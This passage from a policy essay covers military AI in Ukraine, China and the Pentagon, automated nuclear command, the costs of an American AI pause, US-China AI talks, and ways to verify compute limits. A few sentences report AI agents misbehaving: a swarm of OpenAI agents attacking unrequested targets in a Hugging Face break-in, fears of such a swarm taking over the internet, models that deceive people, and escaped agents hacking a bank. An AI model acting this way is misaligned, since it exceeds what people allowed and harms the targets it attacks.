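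Weapons were still becoming more autonomous at the end of 2026. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. It adds that analysts think Russia has been flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are easier to shoot down, to train such systems. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, fears AI may be directing battlefield decisions by 2027.

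### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers divide how armed forces modernise into three stages. Mechanised forces rely on vehicles and engines, "informatized" forces on networks and precision weapons, and "intelligentized" forces on AI. In the last stage, AI would help commanders understand a battle and decide faster than the enemy, and would control large numbers of unmanned weapons.

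The Chinese government has linked this goal to the United States. In its 2019 defence white paper, it wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", accused the United States of innovating "in pursuit of absolute military superiority", and warned that China could fall a technological generation behind. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, found in a 2017 study that its strategists had closely followed American plans for military AI and had been impressed by AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

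China also has domestic reasons to field military AI. Its army has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own newspapers complain that some officers can't judge a situation or make operational decisions. AI that advises commanders would appeal to such an army whatever the Americans were doing.

China's military tenders show what the army wants more clearly than why it wants it. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had presented a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that February. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. A tender doesn't prove that the army received a working product, and the researchers' claim doesn't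 show whether the assessments were any good.

Norinco presented its vehicle only a month after DeepSeek released R1. The free release of a good Chinese model may explain the timing more simply than a new American weapon would. Civilian competition can therefore speed up military AI even if generals aren't reacting to each other.

### The Pentagon's hurry

American officials have been more explicit about China. In August 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said they would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. That reason would have applied even if China had no military AI. The newsletter *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that an American plan to deploy thousands of inexpensive drones fell short of expectations,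 so rivalry can motivate a programme without ensuring that it succeeds.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon that describes military AI as a race and refers to keeping a lead over "our adversaries", though that passage doesn't name China. The strategy calls for the armed forces to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here could mean either agreement among officials or AI that does what people intend. On either reading, the strategy is one of the clearest written examples of a government accepting less care because it believes it is in a race.

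The strategy also required officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and allowed most military uses of Claude, but it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute became public in February 2026, after reports that the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The Pentagon ended the contract and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though a federal judge blocked the label in March.

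The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That dispute over authority could have arisen without a foreign rival. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also told CBS News that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he didn't rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to help with research to improve reliability.

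Anthropic's refusal did little to slow the Pentagon, because other American companies were willing to supply it. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Court filings later showed that the military had used xAI's Grok in Maven, its system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, during the war with Iran. A Pentagon official said the system supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

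### Was the 2015 letter right?

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed it. The signatories warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". They expected these weapons to become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare materials. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

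They were right about the cost and right that such weapons were years rather than decades away, but less accurate about what would spread first. The letter defined autonomous weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention, and it excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets people choose. The Molniya and most Ukrainian drones with AI guidance therefore fall outside its definition. Late versions of the V2U probably fall within it, but there are far fewer of them.

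The letter's prediction about what would start the race has mixed support. The Pentagon announced in 2014 that it would seek new technologies, including AI, to stay ahead of China and Russia, and Chinese strategists paid attention. That looks like the reaction the letter described, although the United States had not yet fielded the weapons in question. In Ukraine, however, the pressure came from wartime jamming rather than from the example of a foreign power's autonomous weapon. The prediction is also hard to disprove because the letter gave no date and didn't define a global arms race.

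### Nuclear command

Fear of a first strike can tempt a weaker nuclear state to automate its response. An attack that killed its leaders or cut their communications within minutes would leave no one able to order the launch of its surviving missiles. A system that launched them automatically would make such an attack less attractive. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI-assisted cyberattacks could add to the fear by threatening command systems.

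The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, in the 1980s, when its leaders feared that new American missiles could destroy Moscow with almost no warning. Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", was only partly automatic. Once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, if it detected signs of nuclear explosions and couldn't reach the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that transmitted launch orders to the remaining missiles. The Soviets had considered leaving out the officers but decided against it.

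Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that leaders who trusted it could wait to find out whether a warning was real, because they no longer had to fire before the first missile landed. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter largely secret, so it did little to deter an American attack.

North Korea has come closest to announcing something similar. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't mention AI, and it may only mean that officers have standing orders. A state that fears losing its leaders can authorize generals in advance to launch, or hide more of its missiles, without letting a computer make the decision.

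Using AI to launch nuclear weapons would be risky. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could miss things people grasp intuitively, or that an enemy could manipulate it. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that assumed everyone was rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Drone makers in Ukraine improve their software by trying it in combat and discarding what fails, but nobody can do that with a nuclear launch system.

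The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China affirmed the same principle in November 2024, when Xi Jinping met Joe Biden, but Russia had not made a matching pledge by the end of 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a government is keeping such a promise. Most of the pledges allow AI to analyse warnings and recommend a response, so a president could make the final decision with only a few minutes to question the AI's conclusions.

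## Could the leading states slow down without being overtaken?

The United States could slow down for a few months without being overtaken, because Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind. But Dario Amodei, who has made the best-known proposal for slowing down, would like an extra year or two for safety work. To get that much time, the United States would need either a longer lead or an agreement with China. So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but neither has promised to limit what its companies build.

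### What a pause would cost

Suppose Chinese models are six months behind and every American company stops improving its models for three months. If Chinese companies keep working at full speed, they make three months of progress and end up three months behind. If they work at half speed, they make a month and a half of progress and end up four and a half months behind.

The table gives the American lead at the end of pauses of different lengths.

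| Length of pause | Chinese companies at full speed | Chinese companies at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4.5 months | 5.25 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months |
| 12 months | China 6 months ahead | None |

Slowing down uses up the lead just as stopping does. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones worked at full speed, a six-month lead would last a year. In that year the American companies would give up six months of progress, the same as in a six-month pause.

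A pause could set American companies back less than it first appears, because they would keep installing chips while they waited and could use them to make up some of the lost ground afterwards. But rapid progress straight after a pause would partly defeat its purpose.

The example also assumes that all the American companies stop together. If only one stops, another American company takes the lead, and the gap with China hardly changes.

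### Would China slow down too?

Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would advance if the best American models stopped improving, because that has never happened for long. The more these companies rely on copying, the more they would slow down. Distillation, theft and American research papers can take them only as far as the leader has got, while falling costs and their own research can take them further.

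During a pause, Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale until they caught up, and would lose that help only when they tried to go further. A three-month pause would therefore probably not slow them much, so the full-speed column is the better guide to short pauses. In a longer pause, they would have to make more of the discoveries themselves, so China would be more likely to catch up than to get far ahead.

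Chinese companies might not want to slow down even then. A company that sees itself as a fast follower could respond to a pause by waiting or by trying to take the lead. Theoretical models also reach different conclusions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower always races until it has caught up, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a believable promise to slow down can persuade rivals to do the same.

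The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own. Chinese officials seem more worried about losing control of AI than Soviet officials were about biological weapons, but they have not offered to slow down if the United States does.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

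He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need governments' support.
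3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had started work. He was also pleased that the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

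He also wants the United States to keep its lead, and the two aims are hard to combine. If China kept going at full speed, a year's delay would turn a six-month American lead into a six-month Chinese one. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be long enough, but the United States doesn't have it, so the extra year depends on the third step. Amodei seems aware of this. Qi reported that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

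### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It is continuing smaller-scale research. It has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

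In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, only about 5–7% of six weeks. A small effect makes sense because Anthropic is one of several companies at the frontier and is still doing much of its own research.

If that estimate is roughly right, the delay gives China almost nothing and the rest of the world almost no extra time. It could still make Anthropic's next model safer, since six weeks is useful for fixing known problems. It could also set an example, and a similar delay at OpenAI or Google would be evidence that others were following it.

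### The American objection and the Chinese one

American opponents of slowing down mostly say that China would gain. Mike Johnson repeated in late September that heavy regulation would make the United States lose the race. Trump said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. But in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

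Chinese critics say the proposal would benefit America. Qi quotes Li Yong, a trade researcher, as well as the experts who called the proposal containment. Li thinks AI companies want an excuse for failing to turn their huge investments into an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said that Americans expect others "to do to them what they would do to others". The Foreign Ministry's spokesman warned more generally that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would get in the way of governing AI well.

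Ma Jihua, one of the experts, wrongly predicted in mid-September that no company would actually slow down. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. In Ma's defense, both delays were short, and the United States kept its lead despite them.

The two objections can't both be right about the same policy. If American companies slowed down and did nothing else, China would catch up, so the policy wouldn't contain it. If the United States also cut off enough chips to slow China by the same amount, the American lead would survive and the Chinese complaint would be fair. Amodei wants American companies to slow down and the government to tighten the chip controls, so each side can object to the half of his plan that it dislikes.

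### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China were discussing the dangers of AI before Trump returned to office. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Their governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

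Under Trump, AI became part of the US-China trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Having trade officials run the discussions could make it easier to bargain over chips and safety together, but those officials may know little about how to test or control a frontier model.

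Trump did not seem to want more than talks. On the same day, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported. But Xi called for safeguards during the visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

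The table compares each side's account of the three main meetings between the leaders.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | How either side would check |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue that meets again by November, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue that meets again in November, and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident, and what to report |
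| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump: "joint guardrails". Bessent: people take part in major military decisions | Xi: more coordination on safety, and AI that always remains under human control | What the guardrails are, and whom they bind |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which are nearly identical. They commit each government to exchange views and set up the channel, but neither limits training, chips or military use. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round, but there is no clear public sign that it took place.

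The channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it was an accident. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents it is for.

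The channel will also help only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, which suggests that both see the problem.

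### "Joint guardrails"

Trump's remarks are a poor guide to American policy. On 29 September, three days after the White House announced the dialogue, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. On 19 November he told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. The same day, after meeting Xi, he told Fox News that they both supported safety rules and would work on reasonable ones, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

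The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is no more specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to the account, they agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it doesn't specify whether the plan will cover AI. It reports no comments on AI from Trump.

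The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most concrete version, saying both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account doesn't mention military AI, so China has not publicly committed to what Bessent described. The agreement he described would also cover only "major" operations, which excludes a drone picking its own target, as Russia's V2U probably does.

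Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. In the same interview he said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States had also tightened its restrictions on advanced chips that week, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the friction this caused. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

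### Counting and locating chips

Any real limit on AI development would need checks, because each side would suspect the other of training models in secret. Chips are the obvious thing to check, because training a frontier model takes a lot of them and few factories can make the best chips. If inspectors counted the chips leaving each factory, they would know roughly how much compute each country had.

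The count would have to start with existing chips, and nobody knows how many China has. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s, enough for a dozen training runs of 100,000 chips each. Factory records can also be misleading, as TSMC's illicit production for Huawei showed.

A chip can also help to prove where it is by exchanging a signal with a computer at a known place. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply comes back in 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres and the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. Using several computers in different places can narrow down the area.

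Location checks would miss any chip that its owner had disconnected from the internet, although losing contact with a chip would at least be suspicious. They would also miss older chips without the feature, and Huawei's chips unless China agreed to add it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software, so the method is fairly close to ready for new American chips. China is much further from agreeing to it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking functions or back doors, which Nvidia denied.

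### Watching data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need power lines, substations and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI already uses commercial satellite pictures to estimate the size of the biggest ones, and governments have better satellites. This method is the most ready to use, and it doesn't need the other country's permission.

But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. A data centre answering customers' questions can look much like one training a new model. It can look even more like one running thousands of AI models that do AI research, because both are running finished models. Satellites would therefore be worst at spotting recursive self-improvement, the activity that worries Amodei most.

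They would also miss small sites, which matter more each year as methods improve. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes 100,000 H100s running for three months, and better methods cut the computing needed by three quarters each year, in line with Amodei's estimate of how fast costs fall. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would shrink as follows.

| Years from now | Chips needed | Power needed |
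|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 1 | 25,000 | 35 megawatts |
| 2 | 6,250 | 9 megawatts |
| 3 | About 1,560 | 2 megawatts |
| 4 | About 390 | 0.5 megawatts |

After four years the chips would fit into about 50 servers, which a company could put in an ordinary office building. An agreement based on compute would therefore need to lower its limit every year, and after a few years the limit would restrict many harmless users. A country could also spread one training run over several small sites, though connecting them would slow the training.

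The problem would be less severe if the agreement also slowed research. Finding better methods takes many experiments, which require chips. But counting hardware can't reveal a good idea, and a researcher who had one could use it years later.

### Inspectors and spies

Inspectors could find out what a data centre is doing, but it is difficult to let them see enough without revealing the model's weights or the company's methods. Yonadav Shavit proposed one solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would repeat small parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched the fingerprints.

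This would catch a company that lied about a training run on registered chips. It would miss unregistered chips and reveal little about what people did with a finished model. It is also far from ready, because engineers still have to build the system, and Chinese and American experts would each have to convince themselves that the other side had not tampered with it.

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. However, an AI training run is harder to recognise than a missile, and an inspector could take a copy of the model home on a memory stick.

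The evaluators now working inside Anthropic are the nearest thing to AI inspectors. They may show that outsiders can inspect AI companies without leaking secrets. But Amodei's example of a suitable team is METR, an American organisation, and China would have little reason to trust its findings. China would probably want its own people inside American companies, which already accuse Chinese companies of copying their models.

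Intelligence agencies would fill some of the gaps. They can intercept messages and recruit staff, and a project with hundreds of researchers would be hard to keep secret. They don't need anyone's consent and are already at work. Their record is mixed, though, since they misjudged both the Soviet bomb and the Soviet biological weapons programme. A small group with a new algorithm would be harder to find than either. A government that detected cheating might also be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its source.

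These methods can be imperfect as long as a government would notice cheating in time. If American companies paused under an agreement with a six-month lead while China secretly worked at full speed, the United States would have six months to find out before China caught up. If AI made China's research ten times faster, the United States would have only about 18 days. An agreement would therefore be much easier to police before AI speeds up research than afterwards.

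### Does a bigger lead help?

That arithmetic supports Anthropic's view that safety talks with China will go best if America is far ahead. With a two-year lead, the United States could tolerate slow inspections and some cheating. China would also have a stronger reason to sign an agreement, because otherwise America's advantage would keep growing.

But a country that is far behind has a good reason to refuse. If both sides froze their AI where it was, China would be agreeing to stay two years behind for as long as the freeze lasted. Experts who already see a slowdown as containment would easily believe that the freeze was meant to keep China behind. For years, China refused to join American and Russian nuclear arms talks on the same grounds, because its arsenal was so much smaller.

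In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once an international system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan, which would have left it without a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

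The naval treaty of 1922 is a better precedent for Anthropic's position. Japan accepted three large warships for every five that the United States and Britain each had, partly because it knew the Americans could easily outbuild it. But Japan resented the ratio, and in 1934 it announced that it would leave the treaty. A large lead may therefore help persuade a rival to sign an agreement without making the agreement last.

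A lot would depend on what the United States offered in return. It could trade chips for inspections, giving China more compute as it opened its data centres. Amodei's plan rules this out, because he wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". He has a reason, since China would still have any chips it received under an agreement if it later cheated. But his plan would then offer China only slower American progress at the frontier and a smaller chance of disaster. Chips may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply.

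Recent diplomacy slightly supports Anthropic's position. Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety in the same week that Washington tightened its chip rules, so tighter rules don't always end talks. But China sacrificed nothing by talking, and neither government has yet publicly asked the other to give up anything it wanted to build.
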